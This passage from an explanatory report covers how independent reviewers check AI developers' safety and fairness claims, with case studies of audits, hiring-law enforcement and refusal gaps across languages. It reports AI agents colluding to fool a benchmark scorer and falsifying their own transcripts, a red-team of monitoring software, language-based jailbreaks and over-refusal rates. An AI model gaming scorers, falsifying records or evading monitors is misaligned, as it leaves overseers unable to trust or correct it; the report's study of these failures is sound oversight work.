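A filter that worked in testing may not be working for customers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). The disclosure led to a revised assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Rerunning old tests in a laboratory is unlikely to reveal such a gap, because the filter may still work there.

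A reviewer can check a safeguard in live use by using the same product as customers to send harmless requests that the filter should block. The logs should show whether the filter caught them and whether anyone looked at the alerts. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to develop statistical "signatures" of a model, which would let them confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer deployed.

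A reviewer has to repeat the check when the system changes. A developer can give a model a new tool or loosen a filter without changing the model itself, and either change may make a recent audit inaccurate. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when one of them is no longer met.

### Writing down what remains unknown

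For the chemical weapons example, a reviewer who had finished these checks might write:

*Our reruns agreed with the developer's results. If its 300 tests were independent, the model's failure rate on requests like these is probably below 1%. We found no failures in our own tests, which included long conversations in four languages. We do not know how the model responds to attackers who have weeks to prepare, and we could not rule out that it recognised our tests. This conclusion lapses if the developer changes the model or its filters.*

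Readers also need to know where the evidence came from. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) listed the public evidence separately from what Anthropic had shared privately, so readers can see which parts outsiders could check. The reviewer should also list any requests the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

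### What the reviewer needs to see

Testers distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the reviewer can send requests and read the answers. Gray-box access also lets the reviewer see some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access shows all of them, including the weights. But many steps in checking a finding depend more on the company's systems, staff and documents than on the model.

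| Step | Model | Systems | Staff | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | None | None | Whoever wrote the finding | The full report, without redactions |
| List the assumptions | None | A description of the safeguards | Testers and safeguard engineers | Past incidents and internal risk assessments |
| Inspect the test design | None | The grading software | Testers | Test questions, grading rules and a list of every run |
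| Rerun a sample | The exact version tested | The original test set-up | Someone who can explain the settings | Transcripts of the original tests |
| Try new tests | Versions with and without safeguards | A private place to run tests | Technical support | Earlier test results |
| Check live use | The version customers use | Live filters, monitors and logs | People who handle alerts | Records of changes |
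| State what is unknown | None | None | Staff who can correct factual errors | A record of refused requests |

An evaluator working remotely can do most of this if the developer cooperates, but the live check is difficult. The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders may struggle to verify that the copy matches the original, which changes constantly. They also argue that working on site is safer, because the developer doesn't have to expose credentials for its most sensitive systems over the internet.

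### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's claims. As the levels rise, the auditor checks more of those claims directly and eventually allows for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what a reviewer could conclude | What the reviewer could still miss |
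|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, logs and interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure" | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
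| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | "The company has carried out no large training run in secret" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

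AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels are not yet feasible and might cost several million dollars a year. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market for this work.

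The levels are useful because they stop a developer from presenting three weeks of remote testing as a full audit. But they mostly measure how little the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL-4 team could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the developer ran its 300 tests honestly and still not know whether an attacker would find something the tests missed.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026, METR tested the monitoring software in use at Anthropic. A METR researcher with access to the company's internal systems played the part of a misbehaving agent and tried to get past the software.

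The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw that could have left some agents' activity largely unmonitored. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably not have found it.

Despite the researcher's success, METR judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for Anthropic's current models. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes that the monitors did not read, whereas an AI agent would have to do much of its planning in written reasoning that they can read. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had seen the notes. METR's overall judgment seems fair, but it depends on models continuing to plan in writing.

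The exercise had only one tester and covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR used the results in a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found several new weaknesses. Both reviews had the inside access of a higher assurance level, but neither lasted the months that Brundage and colleagues require for AAL-2.

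### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was instead meant to establish what OpenAI's agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July 2026, but the company invited them back twice in August.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, so the investigation did not validate the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its planned fixes.

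OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not themselves take it from OpenAI's systems. They also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down.

On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Any reviewer working from a developer's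 selection could use a similar check to estimate how much is missing.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some had also falsified parts of their own records, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small trials. Reviewers rely on transcripts at almost every step, so even small-scale falsification is worrying.

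METR disclosed weaknesses in its own work. The AI agents that did much of the analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. In one early draft, an analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart and nobody noticed for some time.

METR's relationship with OpenAI also limited the review. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the review. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that this worry had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

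Six days was also too short to find out how the agents' behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of the root causes, could take weeks or months.

### Is the science good enough to audit?

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that their profession broadly accepts, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules. One could therefore argue that independent review is premature and possibly harmful, because a reviewer who reruns a bad test and gets the same result makes the test look better than it is.

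Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated by August 2026, meaning the models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. An auditor could confirm all of those scores without learning much about the risk.

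A reviewer doesn't need a perfect test to notice that a claim lacks support, as METR's review of the survey in Anthropic's February report shows. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the report did not contain adequate evidence for this. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR did not need a mature science of evaluation to see that the sample was too small or that a missing answer was not a "no". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that anticipates Anthropic's corrections, reached the same conclusion.

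This reply seems right, but it settles less than a developer's board would like. An unsupported safety finding doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so someone still has to decide whether to release it. Who that should be is a question about escalation. Reviewers may also disagree about how much support is enough, which is another reason to set the acceptable failure rate before testing begins.

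METR also had evidence that a reviewer would not have before a release. It agreed with Anthropic partly because there had been no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field, and such reports could only have appeared after people outside Anthropic had started using the model.

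## How a reviewer checks a fairness finding

Before rerunning any tests, a reviewer should ask which measure of fairness the developer chose and why, because a tool can meet one measure and fail another. For example, a developer might claim that its tool for screening job applicants treats two groups equally because it passes the same share of each, even though it makes mistakes more often about one of them.

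### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure compares how often each group gets a favourable result:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

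Take a screening tool that passes 120 of 200 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails the rule. The gap between the rates is 15 percentage points. If *p* is a group's selection rate and *n* its number of applicants, the 95% interval for the gap is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

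This gives an interval of about 5 to 25 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the tool had passed 24 of 40 applicants in group A and 18 of 40 in group B, the impact ratio would still be 0.75. But the interval would run from about −7 to 37 points, so the reviewer could not rule out that the tool favours group B.

Even with the larger sample, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that the tool passes group B less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

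Small samples also produce false alarms. If a tool passed two groups at the same underlying rate of 52.5%, it would still fail the four-fifths rule by chance nearly 30% of the time with 40 applicants in each group, and about 2% of the time with 200 in each. An audit that compares a dozen small groups will therefore often find at least one low ratio, even if the tool has no bias.

The four-fifths rule can also miss a real difference. If a tool passed 50% of one group and 42% of another, with 10,000 applicants in each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, but the ratio would be 0.84, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. A reviewer therefore needs the counts as well as the ratios.

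### Error rates and why the measures conflict

Selection rates take no account of whether the applicants could do the job. Error rates do:

false negative rate = qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants

false positive rate = unqualified applicants passed ÷ all unqualified applicants

Suppose the employer later learns that 120 applicants in group A were qualified but only 60 in group B. The same tool, with the same 120 and 90 passes, could then have produced these results:

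| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 120 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants passed | 96 | 48 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 24 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of passed applicants who were qualified | 80% | 53% |

The developer could truthfully report that the tool makes errors equally often in both groups. A critic could just as truthfully reply that it fails the four-fifths rule. An employer might complain that a pass is much less reliable when the applicant belongs to group B.

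Better engineering would not remove the conflict entirely. Even a perfect tool, which passed every qualified applicant and nobody else, would pass 60% of group A and 30% of group B. If the developer made the tool pass 120 people in group B, to match group A, at least 60 of them would be unqualified. The false positive rate for group B would rise to at least 43%, compared with 30% for group A.

The last row of the table is just as hard to equalise. If *b* is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants the tool passes and *f* its false positive rate, then

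share of passed applicants who are qualified = *tb* ÷ (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A tool may pass the same share of qualified applicants in both groups, and the same share of unqualified applicants. If the groups differ in how many of their applicants are qualified, as a share of the group, then the share of passing applicants who are qualified must also differ, unless the tool never passes an unqualified applicant.

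No measure is right for every purpose. Someone worried about good candidates being rejected would look at false negatives. Someone who distrusts the employer's idea of "qualified" would prefer selection rates, which don't depend on it. That distrust would be justified if managers had underrated group B for years and the developer used their ratings to decide who was qualified. Equal error rates would then show only that the tool reproduces the managers' judgments equally well for both groups.

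As with the acceptable failure rate in a safety test, the developer should choose its measure before seeing the results.

### Models without a single use

A general-purpose model is harder to check because it has no fixed pool of applicants and no single decision to count. The same model may rank CVs for one user and explain a diagnosis to another. Developers usually don't know users' race, sex or first language, so they can't simply compare results by group.

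Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by writing their own prompts and changing only one detail. To test hiring advice, a reviewer might submit 1,000 CVs twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. Because only the name differs, it must cause any consistent difference in the answers.

Suppose the model recommends an interview under both names for 600 CVs and under neither name for 340. It recommends 40 only under the white-sounding name and 20 only under the Black-sounding one. The selection rates are 64% and 62%, and the impact ratio is a comfortable 0.97. But the same CVs appear in both groups, so the reviewer can use a more precise interval. If *c* and *d* are the two kinds of disagreement, here 40 and 20, it is

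(*c* − *d*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*c* + *d* − (*c* − *d*)²/*n*)/*n*

The gap is 2 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. If the reviewer had used 2,000 different CVs and found the same selection rates, the interval would have been about −2 to 6 points. The paired test can therefore find a small bias that the four-fifths rule would miss.

Models also give varying answers to identical prompts, so some of the 60 disagreements may have nothing to do with the names. But random disagreements should fall about equally on both sides, so the uneven split of 40 to 20 is the evidence of bias. A name can also suggest age, class or religion, so the reviewer should use many names for each group.

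Many harms lie in the quality of an answer rather than in a yes-or-no decision. A model might answer a medical question politely in any dialect but leave out a warning when the question is in African American English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) addresses this kind of harm. A reviewer could write each question in two dialects and have graders score the answers for accuracy and completeness. The graders should see the question in the same standard wording both times, or their own views of the dialect could affect the scores. People who speak the dialect should check the rewritten questions, because a clumsy version may change the meaning.

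The same approach would work for a claim that a chemistry filter refuses harmless questions no more often in Arabic than in English.

No reviewer can test every use, language and group, so the developer has to state in the finding which ones it tested. It might write, "Changing these 50 names altered interview recommendations for US jobs by less than one percentage point."

### What developers report

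In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how much developers and outsiders disclose about bias and other social effects of models. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. The other 20 combined a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models.

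Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy and environmental cost. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party evaluations 2.64.

The comparison probably makes developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues found most of the third-party work by searching for evaluations of these topics, so a paper that never mentioned bias would not have counted against third-party evaluators, whereas a developer's report that never mentioned it scored 0.

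The scores for individual developers are more informative. These are their averages on the two topics closest to fairness:

| Developer | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 |

Reporting on bias has declined over time. Meta published strong bias evaluations with its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely with its most recent release in the study, and Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern. The decline may not be steady, since the average bias score for all developers rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, although the third-quarter figure covers only 11 models.

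Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company interviewee said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

The scores measure how much detail a developer gives, not the quality of its tests. A developer could score 2 by publishing only a benchmark result. Some bias benchmarks use questions about which of two people did something, without giving enough information to tell. A model can do well on these by always answering "unknown", which reveals little about how it would rank the two people's CVs. A reviewer would have to ask why the developer expects the benchmark score to predict behaviour in the uses that matter.

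### New York's mandatory audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios every year, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit shows a large disparity.

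For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had both.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

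Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, fell below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have had a sensible legal reason, since publishing a low ratio could help someone sue them under federal law, while fines under the city's law start at $500 per violation per day and depend on someone complaining.

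Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because one audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. If *x* applicants are missing this information, Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assigning all of them to one group:

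selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

In the earlier hiring example, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 54% because the group of 40 applicants is unknown. If group A's rate stays at 60%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.90. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. They acknowledge that assigning all the missing applicants to one group is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that some vendors presented as proof of fairness.

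Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there isn't enough historical data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An auditor can do the required calculations correctly on such scores and still learn nothing about the tool. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company's published audit may include little or no data from its own hiring.

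*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law does not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The auditor typically works for the employer, and neither has direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings.

The city did little to correct the employers' mistakes. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its compliance reviews were inaccurate. AI Audits USA, a website about bias audits, reports that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least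 17 instances of possible non-compliance in the same group.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducted about a fifth of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would probably gain from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't make the required calculations more informative.

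### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that went further than New York's but replaced it before it took effect. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the effects of high-risk systems every year. In May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

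Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of care, the annual assessments and the requirement to report discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A company that uses one must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. The human reviewer must have the authority to override the tool.

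These rights could help someone a tool has treated wrongly, but they are a poor substitute for checking a fairness finding. A person reviewing one rejected application cannot see that the tool rejects one group more often than another. The reviewer might uphold each of group B's 110 rejections for a plausible reason without learning that the groups' rejection rates differ.

The law also applies directly to few frontier models. It excludes general-purpose language models if nobody has configured or marketed them for these decisions and their usage policies prohibit this use, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). A developer that sells a version of its model for screening applicants would lose the exclusion and have to tell its customers about the tool's limitations, the kinds of data used to train it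 and how a human should review its output.

Enforcement is uncertain. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026), and at the joint request of both sides, a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement. The attorney general was still writing the detailed rules when the public comment period closed in October.

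### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model predicts whether borrowers will repay, using information about their education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that using education data put graduates of historically Black colleges at a disadvantage. Upstart disputed the report but, after talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let an outsider test the model.

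The three parties jointly chose the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under their agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, Upstart would sign the contract with the firm. Upstart therefore had a reviewer that its critics had also accepted. No frontier developer had arranged this for its embedded evaluators. The agreement let the monitor choose its tests after consulting the parties.

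Before testing began, Upstart changed the model to use graduates' average income instead of grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It also added an adjustment so that colleges serving mainly one racial group were not at a disadvantage on average. The monitor's results therefore apply to the revised model and do not settle whether the original criticism was right.

The monitor first checked whether any variable acted as a stand-in for race, sex, national origin or age. It found no good evidence of this, but its method could not detect stand-ins the model created by combining variables. It then compared approval rates and found a significant disparity for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Relman Colfax stressed in its second report that the disparity was not in itself a legal violation, because the comparison did not control for legitimate differences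 in creditworthiness.

Under US law against discrimination in lending, such a disparity raises three questions. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group? Does it serve a legitimate business need? If so, could a less discriminatory alternative serve that need as well? The monitor assumed that Upstart could justify its model and focused on the third question.

Relman Colfax searched for alternatives to Upstart's lending model by changing the model's settings and trying different combinations of variables. Its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), lists the conditions an alternative had to meet. It could not perform meaningfully worse than the original, and it had to pass ordinary quality checks for lending models. It also could not create or significantly worsen disparities for other groups, or predict their risk much less accurately.

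The search produced an alternative that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor could not simply recommend a replacement. It instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search with every update and adopt any alternative that met the conditions.

Upstart accepted most of this. It agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It also kept a separate test for whether the model overestimates a group's risk of default. Like the measures in the hiring example, the two tests can disagree because a model can predict repayment equally well for two groups and still approve fewer people from one of them.

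The monitor and Upstart disagreed over how much accuracy Upstart should give up. The monitor estimated the range in which the existing model's performance was likely to fall, and would accept any alternative inside that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. Suppose the existing model scores 80, give or take 1, and the alternative scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the alternative. But if Upstart tested both models on the same applicants, as in the paired test of names, it might find the alternative worse by 0.5, give or take 0.2, and reject it.

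Upstart argued that its business depends on accurate predictions because its lenders and investors are very sensitive to risk. The monitor replied that a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. The alternative model was essentially indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default alone. The monitor also warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to be exactly as accurate as the existing model, and that even elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing".

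Upstart seems to have had the better way to measure the difference, but its method doesn't set a limit on how large a difference is acceptable. Using the monitor's range as the limit is awkward too, because more test data would normally narrow it. An alternative could then become unacceptable just because Upstart had collected more data. Some lenders set a fixed limit in advance, such as a 5% drop in performance, and use the same limit to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. This seems more sensible, since a lender that accepts such a drop in its ordinary business can't easily justify rejecting it when the change benefits Black applicants.

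The monitor, Relman Colfax, could publish its objection but had no power to make Upstart act on it. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but no court heard the dispute. Upstart proposed a special lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the other parties declined to endorse it. Upstart also developed a new technique for reducing disparities, which the monitor had not validated when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

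## Reviewing safety and fairness in one function

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to treat applicants more equally. A frontier developer can face a similar tradeoff between fairness and safety. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones, and may do so more often for some groups than for others. The developer therefore has to decide whether the same people should check both safety and fairness findings.

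The argument for a single validation function has four steps:

1. Safety findings and fairness findings often concern the same model and the same safeguards.
2. A change that improves one can make the other worse.
3. If different reviewers check them, each may approve a change without seeing its other effects.
4. Someone therefore has to see both.

Each step of the argument is at least partly right, but together the steps support shared evidence and a shared decision better than they support a single team.

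### A filter that works less well in Arabic

Suppose a filter against chemical weapons requests wrongly blocks 100 of 10,000 harmless questions in English and 300 of 10,000 in Arabic. Wrongful blocks are three times as common in Arabic, but the filter still satisfies the four-fifths rule. It passes 97% of the harmless Arabic questions and 99% of the English ones, a ratio of 0.98, well above the 0.8 the rule requires. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 2 percentage points, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4.

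The developer could loosen the filter for Arabic until it wrongly blocks only 100 questions there too. But the looser filter would miss 60 of every 1,000 harmful requests in Arabic instead of 20. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept no more than 30, three reviewers might report the following:

| Reviewer | Existing filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | Acceptable: it misses 2% of harmful requests | Unacceptable: it misses 6% |
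| Fairness only | Unacceptable: wrongful blocks are three times as common in Arabic | Acceptable: the rates are equal |
| Joint | Safe enough but unfair | Fair but unsafe, so the developer needs another remedy |

A fairness reviewer who relied on the four-fifths rule would have accepted both versions.

The joint reviewer would also want to know how many requests of each kind the filter receives. If it handles a million Arabic requests a month and 100 of them are harmful, loosening it would prevent about 20,000 wrongful blocks and let through four more harmful requests. That trade-off might be acceptable for a filter against insults, but probably not for one against chemical weapons.

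Those averages also understate the danger, because attackers try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of getting past the existing filter at least once, and a 71% chance with the looser filter. Attackers don't need to speak Arabic either, since translation software is free.

### Safeguards that vary by language and identity

Researchers have measured such gaps for several years. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests from invented users, each introduced with a short biography. The model refused conservative political requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones.

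It also refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when the user was a woman or Asian-American. This result is less certain, because Li and colleagues found that two sets of invented users from the same ethnic group could also get significantly different refusal rates on such requests.

The gaps between languages can be much larger. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four small open-weight models refused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 100% in English and 7% in Somali. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, which is more than enough to detect differences this large.

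Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies found smaller gaps when they tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was the weakest. In some languages the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, so a reviewer who counted only warnings would have overestimated the safeguards. Most results came from a single run.

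A weak safeguard in Somali gives Somali speakers less protection, which makes it a fairness problem. It is also a safety problem, because anyone can translate a request into Somali. The same overlap appears in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared how often models refused harmful requests aimed at different groups. Among religious groups, models refused most often when requests targeted Jews or Muslims and least often when they targeted Taoists.

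Models can also treat harmless requests differently depending on the language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, but 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, which implies that 14 of its roughly 16 refusals were in these two languages.

The strongest objection to the argument's first step is that safety and fairness overlap only in part. A finding about whether a model can sabotage its developer's research involves no obvious groups to compare, and a biased ranking of CVs may involve no safeguard at all. The overlap is mostly in refusals, filters and moderation, which is a reason to review safeguards jointly but not to merge the other reviews.

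### Whether fairness has to cost safety

The conflict between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones appears in developers' own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model with and without the standing instructions used on Anthropic's website. The instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, but they also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%.

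Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for the model's cyber filters, knowing they would block some harmless work. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones.

Unlike these results, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares groups of users, using more than 24,000 responses from two open-weight models. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were less sanitised, especially on politics and religion. A reviewer who counted only refusals would conclude that dialect speakers get better service, while a safety reviewer would see a way around the safeguards. The researchers used a few artificial dialect phrases, so real speakers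 might get different results.

The main objection to treating the conflict as unavoidable is that better training can reduce both kinds of error. In a harder set of English-only tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests, compared with 8.50% for the older Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 also handled slightly more of the harmful requests safely. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of the medical questions. However, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals increased in Google's Gemma 2 series, even as they nearly disappeared in later Llama models.

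A developer with a release due next week can't wait for a better model. It still has several ways to fix the Arabic filter:

- **Tighten the English filter.** If it also blocked 300 harmless questions, the gap would disappear at no cost to safety. But English speakers would be worse off and Arabic speakers no better off.
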